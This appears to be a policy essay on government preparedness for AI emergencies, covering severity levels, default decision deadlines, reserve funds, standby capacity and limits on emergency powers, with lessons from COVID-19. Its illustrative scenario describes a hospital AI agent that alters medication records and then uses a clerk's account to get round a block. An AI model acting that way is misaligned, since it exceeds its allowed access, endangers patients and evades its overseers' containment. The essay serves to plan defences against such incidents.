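In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), the chair, Heather Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month" and says the UK's governments underestimated the danger partly because of "misleading assurances" that the country was ready. So an exercise may even have slowed the response a little, by making ministers think somebody was dealing with its findings.

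The board also lacked staff. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies, Katharine Hammond, warned that the health department hadn't committed enough resources to the programme. Planners then moved to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, and by January 2019 her team had paused all other work except a few essential activities. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry points out, though, that the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline.

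Finally, the planners had prepared for influenza. Because Cygnus began in week seven of the imagined pandemic, participants did not have to try to stop the virus at the start. No exercise in Britain had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Officials had taken this outlook from a 2011 strategy to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first fifteen weeks, which contained little on preventing them.

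South Korea's tabletop exercise of December 2019 went better partly because the laboratory staff who noticed they lacked a test could make one themselves. British officials could likewise draft the pandemic bill without building or buying anything, and ministers used it in March 2020. Expanding social care, by contrast, needed money and the agreement of many organisations. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an exercise is most likely to save time when the people taking part can fix the problems they find.

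### Severity levels for an AI emergency

An AI safety body could fix one gap with fairly little effort by writing down what counts as an emergency and who acts. RAND's researchers found that developers' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, meaning when to pass a problem to someone more senior. Somani and colleagues say there is also no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control.

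Developers do have another kind of threshold, based on what a model is able to do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025 twelve companies had published policies that limit how capable a model may be before they add safeguards. A company might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Such tests are useful before release, but an engineer can't use them to decide whether an agent that has ignored two instructions is a nuisance or an emergency. Each company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

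China has written a common scale. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. The national standards committee's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They divide the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
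- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

The guidelines ask companies to prepare before an incident, watch for one continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. These phases come from China's general emergency law, so officials who have handled floods or epidemics already know them.

It is harder to say how well this would work in a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. In early 2026 Chinese regulators swiftly restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies because they were worried about data security. They could presumably have done the same without a four-level scale.

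The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models also grades incidents, but only to set reporting deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An emergency procedure also needs deadlines for officials.

The scheme below is one possible version.

| Level | Evidence required | Who decides | If nobody decides in time | What people are told |
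|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Credible report | One believable account of a system acting against instructions | Duty officer, then a second duty officer | After 2 hours, the request for logs goes to a named executive at the developer | Nothing yet |
| 2. Confirmed fault | Logs or a repeated test show that the model did it | Head of the regulator, then a named deputy | After 2 hours, the developer blocks the dangerous function for a day | Affected customers learn what to check |
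| 3. Failed containment | The system gets round a restriction, or the harm spreads | Panel from the regulator, the safety institute and the ministry concerned | After 4 hours, the developer suspends the system in the affected sector | The regulator publishes its reasons |
| 4. National emergency | Deaths, or essential services failing in several sectors | A cabinet minister, then a named deputy | After 1 hour, the decision passes to the deputy | The minister gives regular briefings |

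A default action is what happens if the deadline passes without a decision, like the pause in OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Defaults suit measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. The last row has no automatic shutdown because shutting down the model could kill people if hospitals depended on it. But without one, a minister and a deputy who both hesitate could delay the most serious decision.

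The head of the regulator would have to sign the default actions in advance, as a standing instruction. A court might object that nobody had considered the facts of the case. That risk would be smaller if lawmakers wrote the short, mild defaults into the statute, or if the developer accepted them in its access agreement.

Officials should also prepare public messages in advance. In Cygnus, participants assumed without evidence that they knew how the public would react, and the exercise had no rolling news coverage to correct them. In Crimson Contagion, parts of HHS sometimes gave private health organisations inconsistent or inaccurate guidance. If an agent has altered medication records, hospitals need to know at once which records to check and whether to stop using the agent. A few sentences drafted beforehand, with gaps for the details, would be enough.

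### Seventy-two hours, with and without defaults

This illustrative example uses invented times and returns to the hospital group whose AI agent changes medication records. The hospital calls the safety institute at six on Friday evening. Officials have the same evidence rules, named decision-makers and deputies in both versions of the example, but they have default actions in only one.

| Hour | With default actions | Without default actions |
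|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fri 18:00) | Duty officer asks the developer for logs; its engineer wants a lawyer's approval | The same |
| 2 | Request goes to the developer's named executive | Duty officer leaves the lawyer another message |
| 4 | Logs arrive | Still waiting |
| 6 (Sat 00:00) | Testers confirm the fault; the regulator's head is on a flight and her deputy won't sign | Still waiting |
| 8 | Developer blocks changes to records | Still waiting |
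| 14 (Sat 08:00) | Testers monitor the block | Lawyer wakes up and releases the logs |
| 16 | Testers monitor the block | Testers confirm the fault; the deputy won't sign |
| 20 (Sat 14:00) | Testers find the agent using a clerk's account to change records | The regulator's head lands |
| 22 | Panel disagrees about suspending the agent | She orders the block |
| 24 (Sat 18:00) | Developer suspends the agent in all hospitals | Testers monitor the block |
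| 34 (Sun 04:00) | Testers look for the cause | Testers find the agent using the clerk's account; the panel disagrees |
| 44 (Sun 14:00) | Testers look for the cause | A minister orders the suspension |
| 60 (Mon 06:00) | Testers find the cause | Testers look for the cause |
| 72 (Mon 18:00) | Two hospitals try a repaired agent | Testers are still looking |

The defaults bring the suspension forward by twenty hours. Ten of those hours come from getting the logs sooner, which would do almost no harm in a false alarm. Another four come from not waiting for the regulator's head, and six from not waiting for the minister.

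Suppose the agent makes 100 unwanted changes an hour across all its customers and the block stops 80 of them. With defaults, the number of altered records before the suspension is

8 × 100 + 16 × 20 = 1,120

Without defaults it is

22 × 100 + 22 × 20 = 2,640

But suppose the logs were misleading, and at hour 20 testers discovered that a faulty database had made the changes. Officials would have blocked the agent unnecessarily for twelve hours. If the block costs $2 million a day, as in the earlier example about halt orders, the mistake would cost $1 million, in addition to any harm caused by staff entering the changes by hand.

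The example deliberately includes three delays that a default can remove. If the lawyer, the deputy and the panel had acted promptly, the two versions would have been much the same. Defaults could also cause delay, because a deputy who knows that the block will start at hour 8 anyway has less reason to approve it at hour 6. Managers would need to check afterwards how often officials had let the deadline pass without deciding.

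### When the emergency doesn't match the plan

Some people worry that officials who have practised one plan will follow it even when the facts are different. British influenza planning gives this worry some support. The 2011 strategy was meant to be adaptable to other pandemics, but officials came to COVID-19 without having practised how to stop a virus from spreading. Officials in South Korea and Taiwan believed they could stop its spread with the right systems in place.

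British officials had inherited an assumption that no exercise made them question, so I'm not convinced that too much rehearsal was the problem. If Cygnus had started with the first few patients and a different virus, somebody would probably have asked why Britain couldn't test thousands of people a day. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials rarely asked such "what if" questions.

The Inquiry accepts that exercises are costly, take ministers away from urgent work, and can cover only some possible emergencies. It still recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the design. It also concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons of earlier exercises, which they failed to do. That seems right for testing, which came up repeatedly in those exercises.

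Some preparation carries over from one emergency to another. Ministers told the Inquiry that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the government "match fit" for COVID-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Ministers had a reason to stress these benefits, since the same planning had delayed the pandemic work. Still, an official who already knows whom to call at a medicine supplier will plausibly be quicker in any crisis that affects medicines.

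An AI safety body could therefore concentrate its exercises on roles and contacts, and vary the scenario. The developer might refuse to help in one exercise, and the model might be open-weight in another. At least one alarm should turn out to be false, so that officials also practise lifting an order. Zhang and colleagues suggest simulating past incidents and near misses. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, with the names changed, would be a good choice because organisers could see whether a new team would also let the test continue.

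Such exercises would have to be more frequent than the Inquiry's three-year interval. By the time of Cygnus, seven years after swine flu, organisations were already losing what they had learned from that outbreak. In the monthly test, the duty officer could call every decision-maker and deputy as well as the developer, and there could be a full exercise once a year.

Organisers also have to decide who sees the results. England's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body had gone to court for it, and learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022. The Inquiry recommends that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a list of actions, naming who will carry them out, within six months.

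Publicity might make people less candid, however. The US National Academies list concerns about liability among the barriers to useful after-action reports. A developer would have even more reason for caution, because a report that its staff failed to act for six hours could end up in a lawsuit. An institute could publish the corrective actions, with an owner and a date for each, and keep the record of who hesitated confidential.

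## What do emergency funds and standby capacity cost, and when do they pay?

In the Crimson Contagion exercise of August 2019, the US health department, HHS, had too little money to pay other departments for help. When COVID-19 reached the country five months later, HHS could draw on a small reserve fund within days, but it then waited nearly six weeks for Congress to provide more.

An AI safety body would have much smaller bills than a health department, but it would face some of them, such as the fee for a forensic team, in the first hours of a crisis. It would also have to decide how much to spend each year on standby capacity.

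### Money that officials can spend at once

A government can set up a reserve fund of money the legislature has already voted, which officials may spend once a minister makes a specified finding. It can let officials spend before the legislature appropriates the money, as Britain's Treasury can do through its Contingencies Fund. Or it can sign contracts in advance that fix what a supplier will provide and at what price, often in return for a yearly fee, so that officials only have to place the order.

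Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in 2018. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how officials managed without it. During the 2016 Zika outbreak, the CDC wanted to give pregnant women in Puerto Rico information about prevention, but it couldn't find federal money and had to wait for private donations. HHS can move money between its own accounts, but only up to 1 per cent of each, and officials said they generally planned how to use that allowance at the start of the year.

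In 2020 the money came faster. On 22 January, two days after the first confirmed American case, the health secretary found that the disease could soon become an emergency, which allowed him to use the fund. On 25 January he released $105 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2020 (P.L. 116-123)* (2020). Judging by GAO's figures, this was probably the fund's whole balance. The CDC spent it on airport screening, quarantine, laboratory supplies and staff overtime, among other things.

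The first supplementary appropriation, of $7.8 billion, became law on 6 March, 41 days after the secretary released the reserve money. Most of that time passed before the administration asked for the money on 24 February, and Congress then took eleven days. Officials told GAO that preparing such a request and getting it approved inside the government can take two to three months. A reserve fund is therefore useful even where the legislature can act quickly.

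The fund gave HHS money within a week of the first case, and HHS spent some of it on laboratory equipment and support for the states, but the faulty test kit and the FDA's rules still delayed American testing for most of February.

The fund's trigger was easy to meet because the secretary only had to find a significant potential for an emergency. He didn't formally declare an emergency until 31 January. In the mpox outbreak of 2022, HHS opened the fund 48 days before the formal declaration. A low threshold makes sense for releasing money, since a false alarm wastes some overtime and supplies, while a mistaken halt order takes a service away from its users.

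Congress kept control by checking the spending afterwards. A March 2020 law, reproduced in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), required HHS to report every two weeks for a year if it had committed more than $5 million from the fund. Congress also held back $300 million of the March appropriation until HHS certified that it was about to commit the money already set aside for vaccines, treatments and tests, and that it needed more.

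HHS also has an older reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund, which Congress created in 1983 for emergencies of any kind. Congress last put money into it in 1993, and by June 2023 its balance had fallen to about $57,000, while the infectious disease fund held about $560 million. If the hospital group's AI agent had corrupted prescriptions across the country that year, HHS could arguably have used the older fund but not the infectious disease fund.

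An AI reserve fund should therefore cover any serious AI incident, and somebody should check its balance every year. Its spending limits could rise with the strength of the evidence. For example, a duty officer might be able to spend up to $200,000 in response to a credible report, and the head of the regulator up to $10 million in response to a confirmed fault.

### What Britain paid for speed

British officials had plenty of money for protective equipment in the spring of 2020 but few arrangements for spending it well. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the government had stockpiled for influenza and so lacked items such as gowns. Prices rose daily and sometimes hourly. Senior staff at one local NHS body ordered gowns on Amazon with their own credit cards.

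The health department awarded all its roughly 400 contracts for this equipment without competition. It probably had little choice, since other governments would have bought the goods before a tender closed. But more than 15,000 suppliers made offers, and officials had no good way to sort them. Some officials were handling over 40 cases at once, each taking dozens of calls and emails.

In March 2020 the UK government set up a separate mailbox, which became the High Priority Lane or VIP lane, for offers that came through ministers, MPs and senior officials. The staff who ran it assumed that these offers were more credible. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on procurement, *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), found little basis for this assumption, because nearly two-thirds of the people who referred a supplier had apparently made no checks on it.

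The Inquiry found that 54 of the 430 suppliers in the lane won contracts (13 per cent), compared with 160 of the 15,194 outside it (1 per cent). The National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* had earlier put the figures at 47 of 493 and 104 of 14,892. On either count, suppliers in the lane were more than ten times as likely to win a contract.

Officials who worked on the lane believed its suppliers made better offers, which may explain part of the difference. But these suppliers also got a dedicated caseworker, faster replies and more advice on completing their bids. That was a large advantage because officials generally considered an offer no longer credible after two weeks. All offers later went through the same checks, and Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions. She still concluded that the lane had treated some suppliers unfairly and damaged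 public trust. Late publication of the contracts made that damage worse.

The waste extended well beyond the lane, which accounted for only some of the contracts. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* reported that the department expected to spend £13.1 billion on almost 38 billion items. According to the Inquiry, governments across the UK spent about £14.9 billion and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

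Some of that £10 billion was arguably the price of insurance. In April 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, and running out of masks would have been worse than having too many. But officials also lacked basic information about what hospitals had in stock and how quickly they were using it. On one internal form that month, officials had to explain how they had made sure that a supplier wasn't profiteering. They wrote that they had done no such analysis, because the shortage mattered more.

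Hallett recommends contracts with suppliers that "activate when a pandemic is declared". An AI safety body could sign such contracts with forensic firms as well as cloud companies. It will still get unexpected offers. It would spend far too little to waste billions, but it could easily favour a security firm whose founder knows the minister. It should therefore write down how to rank offers before anyone makes one, and publish every award within a month.

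### Paying for readiness

Contracts signed in advance can fail too. In May 2020 HHS awarded $628 million to Emergent BioSolutions, a company with a vaccine plant in Baltimore, mostly to reserve space for making COVID-19 vaccines. HHS owed more than $27 million a month even if the plant made nothing, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Emergent's finance chief told investors that reserving the space cost the company very little.

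The contract required Emergent to keep its plants ready, but the government already had evidence that the Baltimore plant was not ready. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reports that federal auditors found a "failure of quality systems" there on 1 April. Robert Kadlec, the senior official for emergency preparedness, later said that nobody had told him about such findings before the award. In June an adviser to the government's vaccine programme warned that the plant had spent at least eight years mainly on research and development, and that its staffing plans looked inadequate.

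Emergent then tried to make two vaccines there at once, and the company said the plant was running at full capacity for the first time. Several batches became contaminated, and Emergent had to stop production from April to July 2021. By August 2022, more than 525 million doses had been wasted, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135* (2022). The FDA had released more than 180 million, so on these figures about a quarter of the doses were usable. HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying $330 million.

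Democratic staff in the House wrote these reports and had a political reason to criticise a Trump administration contract, but they relied heavily on inspection records and the company's own emails. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* quotes an Emergent spokesman as saying the company had been "forthcoming with the FDA".

HHS could have made most of the fee depend on a successful production run. Without a successful run, it was paying for space and equipment without knowing whether the staff could use them. An AI institute could make the same mistake with a cloud company that promises 5,000 advanced chips within an hour. Even if the chips were available, the institute's testers might need two days to load a developer's model onto them. It would be safer to pay a small retainer and release the rest of the fee in stages, after each successful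 drill.

The European Union reserved vaccine production capacity with several producers. In June 2023 HaDEA (2023), the EU's executive agency for health and digital programmes, announced contracts to keep factories in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain ready to make up to 325 million doses a year between them in a health emergency. Because the contracts cover several factories and three types of vaccine, a failure at one plant or with one technology needn't stop production. All the factories are in the EU, so a foreign export ban can't hold up the finished vaccines.

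The EU's cost is less clear. HaDEA (2022) described €160 million as the yearly budget when it invited bids, but a European Commission factsheet (2022) gave the same sum as the overall budget. If it is yearly, the EU pays about €0.49 a year for each dose it could order. Emergent's fee was about $324 million a year. The EU signed its contracts after the worst of COVID-19, so we can't tell from that pandemic whether the factories would do better than Emergent's.

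### The economics of vaccine capacity

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, assessed whether such spending is worthwhile for the world as a whole. They first estimated how often pandemics of each size occur. Large pandemics are too rare to count directly, so they used research on epidemics since 1600, which found a stable relationship between the numbers of smaller and larger outbreaks. They then estimated the losses in lives, output, education and skills from a pandemic of each severity.

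One study puts the expected losses from all future pandemics at nearly $18 trillion in today's money, or over $700 billion a year. Its proposed programme would spend $60 billion at the start on vaccine factories and supplies, and $5 billion a year afterwards. According to the study's model, this would be enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. The net gain over waiting for a pandemic before investing would be more than $500 billion.

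On a rough calculation, the programme would cost $185 billion and bring benefits of about $685 billion. This uses a discount rate of about 4 per cent, implied by the estimates of yearly and total losses, at which $5 billion a year for ever is worth $125 billion today. If pandemics did only a third as much harm as estimated, the benefits would still exceed the cost. But if the reserved factories performed like Emergent's and only a quarter of the doses were usable, the benefits would fall to about $170 billion, less than the cost.

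Under the same model, the United States would gain more than $60 billion from its own programme. A country can therefore have good reason to prepare even if others refuse to contribute.

### A break-even test for AI

A similar test for an AI safety body needs only a few quantities. Standby capacity pays if

*p* × *r* × *d* × *L* > *C* + *f* × *W*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of an emergency, *r* the chance that the capacity works when officials call on it, *d* the number of days it saves, and *L* the loss each of those days would have caused. *C* is the yearly cost of the capacity, *f* the number of false alarms a year, and *W* the cost of each false alarm.

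All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the capacity costs $50 million a year, which is about five times what the American testing centre was due to receive in 2026. The yearly chance of an emergency is 5 per cent, the capacity always works and it saves ten days. Ignoring false alarms, the condition is

0.05 × 1 × 10 × *L* > $50 million

so the capacity pays if an emergency does more than $100 million of damage a day. The result gets worse with more realistic assumptions.

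| Assumption | Yearly cost, including false alarms | Break-even loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity always works, no false alarms | $50 million | $100 million |
| A false alarm every five years, at $100 million each | $70 million | $140 million |
| The same, but capacity works half the time | $70 million | $280 million |

Halving the chance that the capacity works doubles the loss needed to justify it, and the false alarms in the second row raise that loss by 40 per cent. Regular drills that improve reliability may therefore be the best use of the next million dollars. However, $100 million could be far too low a figure for a false alarm that halts a popular model. It would have come to less than a dollar for each user who lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

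Strictly, *f* should include only the false alarms that the standby capacity causes. More monitoring will produce more alarms, some of them mistaken, but testers on call can also stop officials from acting on a weak report. If the capacity prevented one $100 million mistake every five years instead of causing one, its net cost would fall to $30 million a year, and the break-even loss in the last row would fall from $280 million a day to $120 million.

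### Which numbers nobody knows

An institute can get quotes for the yearly cost. Exercises can roughly show how many days the capacity saves and how often it works, though they will probably overstate both. The cost of a false alarm depends on which measure officials take and how many people rely on the model, and a developer could estimate it in advance.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a serious AI emergency or how much damage it would do each day. AI has no record comparable to the four centuries of data on epidemics. Small incidents were fairly common in 2026, but they presumably cost far less than $100 million a day, so they are little help in estimating how often a large one will happen.

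The incident reports that California and the EU require might eventually make it possible to estimate how often rare, large AI incidents will happen from the number of common, small ones, as is done for epidemics. That works only if the relationship between the two is stable. Glennerster's slides for *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (with Snyder and Tan, 2022) mention antibiotics as something that changed how often epidemics occur. AI records could go out of date much faster, because a new model may be able to do kinds of damage that older ones couldn't.

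Officials can still use the formula to work out how large the unknown numbers would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. In the earlier example, the hospital group's agent did $1 billion of harm a day across all its customers. At that rate, even the capacity that works half the time would pay for itself if such emergencies happened more than about once in 70 years. Somebody who thinks the true figure is once in 500 years should oppose the spending, but the disagreement would then be about how often such emergencies happen.

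The formula is little help in the worst cases. If *L* includes even a small chance of human extinction, almost any budget passes the test, and so does almost any other spending that might reduce the same risk. The formula also treats every day as equally harmful. An agent that copies itself may do most of its damage on the later days, which makes a faster response worth more than the average implies. But if it does most of its damage in the first hour, saving ten days may be worth very little.

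The test may work best for comparing measures. Suppose a contact list and monthly test calls cost $1 million a year and save one day. If the chance of an emergency is 5 per cent and the measures always work, they pay when a day of the crisis costs more than $20 million. If the other $49 million of the package saves nine more days, it pays only when a day costs more than about $109 million. An institute that can't persuade a finance ministry to fund the whole package should therefore start with the contact list and test calls.

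### Work between emergencies

Standby capacity costs less if its staff do useful work while they wait, such as testing new models. If this routine work is worth $35 million a year, only $15 million of the $50 million annual cost is for preparedness, and the break-even loss in the last row of the table falls from $280 million a day to $140 million.

Routine work also keeps people in practice, but only if it resembles the emergency work. Emergent's plant had done research and development for years, which left it unprepared for large-scale production. An institute that spends its time studying whether models can help make weapons could be similarly unprepared to reconstruct what an AI agent did to a hospital's records. It could spend some of its routine time reading real incident logs, and once a year run a job as large as the one it would face in a crisis.

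The institute also has to be able to drop its routine work, even though somebody will be waiting for the results, perhaps a developer with a launch date or a minister with a speech to give. The director could publish in advance which tests would stop in an emergency and for how long, and developers could agree to this in their access agreements.

The opposite danger is that routine work crowds out preparation for a crisis, much as preparation for a no-deal Brexit crowded out Britain's pandemic planning. A finance ministry may see testers who are busy every day and conclude that there is no spare capacity to pay for, or that the institute could manage with fewer people. A separate budget line for drills, reserve contracts and on-call pay would at least make any cut visible.

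### Who should pay?

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry that pays for a particular public service. The argument for charging AI developers is that they create the danger and profit from the models. They would also benefit from a competent response, because an accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them. Each would still prefer the others to pay, so voluntary contributions probably wouldn't raise enough. Medicine offers two precedents, since drug companies pay fees to the FDA for reviewing their products and manufacturers help fund the WHO's influenza framework.

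The levy would be a small burden on the companies that pay it. If their combined revenues were $100 billion a year, a charge of 0.05 per cent would raise $50 million.

A stronger objection to a levy is that a safety institute might become dependent on the companies it supervises. If three developers provided most of its budget, they could press for a lower rate whenever it criticised them. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the rate for several years at a time and having the treasury collect the money, so that the institute never negotiated with the companies. Levy revenue would also fall in an industry slump, when companies might be cutting their own safety staff.

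A levy on revenue would also miss some sources of risk. A developer can give an open-weight model away and earn nothing from it directly, and models used only inside a company bring in no sales. A levy based on the computing power used in training would catch more of these cases, though it would penalise a university that trained a large model for research. A country without large developers could charge foreign companies on their local sales, but it couldn't easily tax those that only publish their models online.

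The case for taxpayer funding is simpler. Everyone benefits from a faster response, including people who never use AI, and governments use the same testers for national security work that no developer made necessary. Tax funding also keeps the institute independent of the industry, but leaves it exposed to ministers who want to cut budgets or who dislike its findings.

Sharing the cost seems reasonable. A levy could pay for standby capacity, which has a predictable yearly cost, and taxpayers could provide the reserve fund, because nobody can predict how much an emergency will cost. The government could then recover some of the emergency spending from the developer responsible.

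But a developer that expects a large bill has a reason to keep quiet about an incident, and the losses from the delay might exceed what the government recovers. The law could waive the charge for developers that report promptly, or limit it to the costs that built up after a developer knew about the incident and failed to report it.

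## How could emergency powers over AI be misused, and which limits help?

Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan declared a state of emergency in March 2020 and issued nearly 200 orders in the following months, covering shops, schools, offices and travel. The dispute was over whether she could extend the emergency indefinitely, since nobody disputed that she could declare one. On 2 October the state's supreme court ruled that she had acted illegally by continuing it without the legislature. Days later the state health department issued new mask rules and limits on gatherings under a different law. This account comes from the Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026). The centre is not neutral, since its legal foundation helped bring the case.

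An emergency power over AI could be hard to end. Officials could use it to hurt a company they see as a political opponent, to help that company's competitors, or to control what people can ask and read. A regulator that depends on the developers might fail to use the power when it should.

### What governments did in 2020

Hungary is probably the best-known case of emergency powers being misused during COVID-19. In 2020 a new law let its government rule by decree. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pandemic backsliding* that the wording was vague enough to cover matters unrelated to the pandemic. But Hungarian democracy was already weakening. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, lists Hungary with El Salvador, India and other countries where scholars think executive power was already growing and the pandemic accelerated it. Hungary is therefore good evidence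 of what a government that wants more control can do with a vague law, but weaker evidence about other governments.

Edgell and colleagues looked for such abuses in 144 countries between March and December 2020. They counted a lockdown as a violation of democratic standards only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or brutally enforced. Even so, only 14 countries had no violations. Fifty-one imposed emergency measures without an end date, 29 seriously weakened the legislature's ability to hold the government to account, and 90 placed major restrictions on the media.

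Leaders often defended such measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues tested this by comparing each country's violations with its reported COVID-19 deaths, adjusting for earlier deaths, health spending, age and other factors. They found no clear relationship. More violations were associated with slightly fewer deaths, but chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about half the time.

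The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in this result. Governments that silence journalists can also hide deaths. Estimates of excess deaths gave a similar answer, but they covered only 63 countries, none in sub-Saharan Africa. Violations were also associated with more deaths in the third quarter of the year and fewer in the fourth, so the average conceals two opposite patterns. Still, these data give little support to the claim that abuses saved lives.

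The study doesn't rule out that democratic limits cause delay. Edgell and colleagues cite two other studies which found that more democratic countries were slower to close schools and start lockdowns. The question is therefore which limits cause delay and which could prevent abuse without it.

### What makes officials declare an emergency?

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined which constitutions made this more likely. They scored each constitution on how hard it made it to declare an emergency, for example by requiring parliament's consent, and on what the government gained by declaring one, such as the power to censor the media, seize property or dissolve parliament.

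Governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare an emergency, while the difficulty of declaring one made no clear difference. Governments were also more likely to declare one as infections rose, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's own estimates, so their conclusion that the epidemic's severity was irrelevant goes too far. Officials seem to have responded to both the danger and the power they stood to gain.

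If the same is true of AI, lawmakers may prevent more misuse by limiting what an emergency order can do than by requiring more officials to sign it. Officials would be less tempted to misuse a power to suspend one model for two weeks than a power to direct the whole industry until further notice.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Among emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions were also associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. Surprisingly, better rule of law was associated with a higher risk too, possibly because countries with strong legal systems have more rules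 for a hurried government to break.

Most governments did not keep all their new pandemic powers, at least where researchers could measure this. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 countries had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, compared with 48 a year earlier. Courts and parliaments in many democracies had resisted. But judges also made some governments withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

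### American limits after the event

American states corrected their emergency laws only after governors had used them. In 2021 legislators proposed more than 300 measures in 45 states to limit governors' emergency powers, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). Pennsylvania voters amended their constitution that year so that emergency declarations expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

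Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, closed bars and restaurants for Thanksgiving Eve 2020 with two days' notice. One brewery owner in Bethlehem had spent more than $10,000 on a heated patio, but the order covered outdoor dining too. Hundreds of businesses defied the restrictions. A 21-day limit wouldn't have prevented that order, but because the emergency had begun in the spring, the governor would have had to win the legislature's support long before November.

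In Michigan, Governor Whitmer kept more of her powers. The Mackinac Center counts 30 laws that give state officials emergency powers, and in 2022 Whitmer vetoed eight bills that would have limited those powers.

The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* explains that a US president can declare a national emergency alone and veto a resolution to end it, so in practice the emergency continues unless Congress has a veto-proof majority to stop it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have reversed this default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill passed its committees in December 2024 with one vote against, but according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress.

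### Was the June 2026 order aimed at Anthropic?

Some people suspected that the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to punish Anthropic, because the company and the Trump administration had been in conflict for most of the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a Pentagon directive had restricted government agencies' use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw the directive out, according to Geo News (2026).

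The earlier threat of export controls and a letter that stated a risk without giving facts both fit the suspicion. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but the order named only Anthropic's models.

But the alarm came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to harm it, and officials say they first asked for a voluntary fix. Officials lifted all the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if they saw Anthropic as an enemy. They also put pressure on a competitor, OpenAI, which limited its release of GPT-5.6 at their request.

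A government that wanted to frighten Anthropic rather than ruin it might have behaved the same way. The public evidence shows that officials had a motive and an opportunity, but not that they acted on the motive. Even if officials issued the order in good faith, they made it hard to defend by withholding the evidence.

Repeating a test on other developers' models helps officials judge the danger and would also guard against favouritism. If a rival's model gave the same result, officials would have to treat both alike or explain the difference. There might be a good reason, such as one model having far more users. Without this comparison, an order against one company could send its customers to a competitor whose product is equally dangerous.

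### Control over what people can ask

In 2020, governments mostly suppressed information by acting against individual journalists and outlets. Belarus detained a journalist over an article that questioned the official COVID-19 figures, and Tanzania closed several news outlets. An order to a large AI developer to suppress information could affect far more people at once, because hundreds of millions may ask the same model their questions.

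A partial order could do harm less visibly than a complete shutdown. Officials with the power to disable a dangerous capability might decide that answering questions about a protest, or about the government's handling of the emergency, was dangerous. They would also be poor judges of truth, since Edgell and colleagues found official disinformation about COVID-19 in 39 countries.

An essay published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes how an American president could gain from an AI-enabled attack. The attack would justify broad emergency action, and courts have tended to defer to presidents in emergencies since the Civil War. AI-written propaganda could then drown out other voices. This is a forecast, and emergency powers don't always lead to censorship. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments that declared an emergency in early 2020 were no more likely to act against journalists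 than those that didn't. However, 52 per cent of autocracies with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with limited powers.

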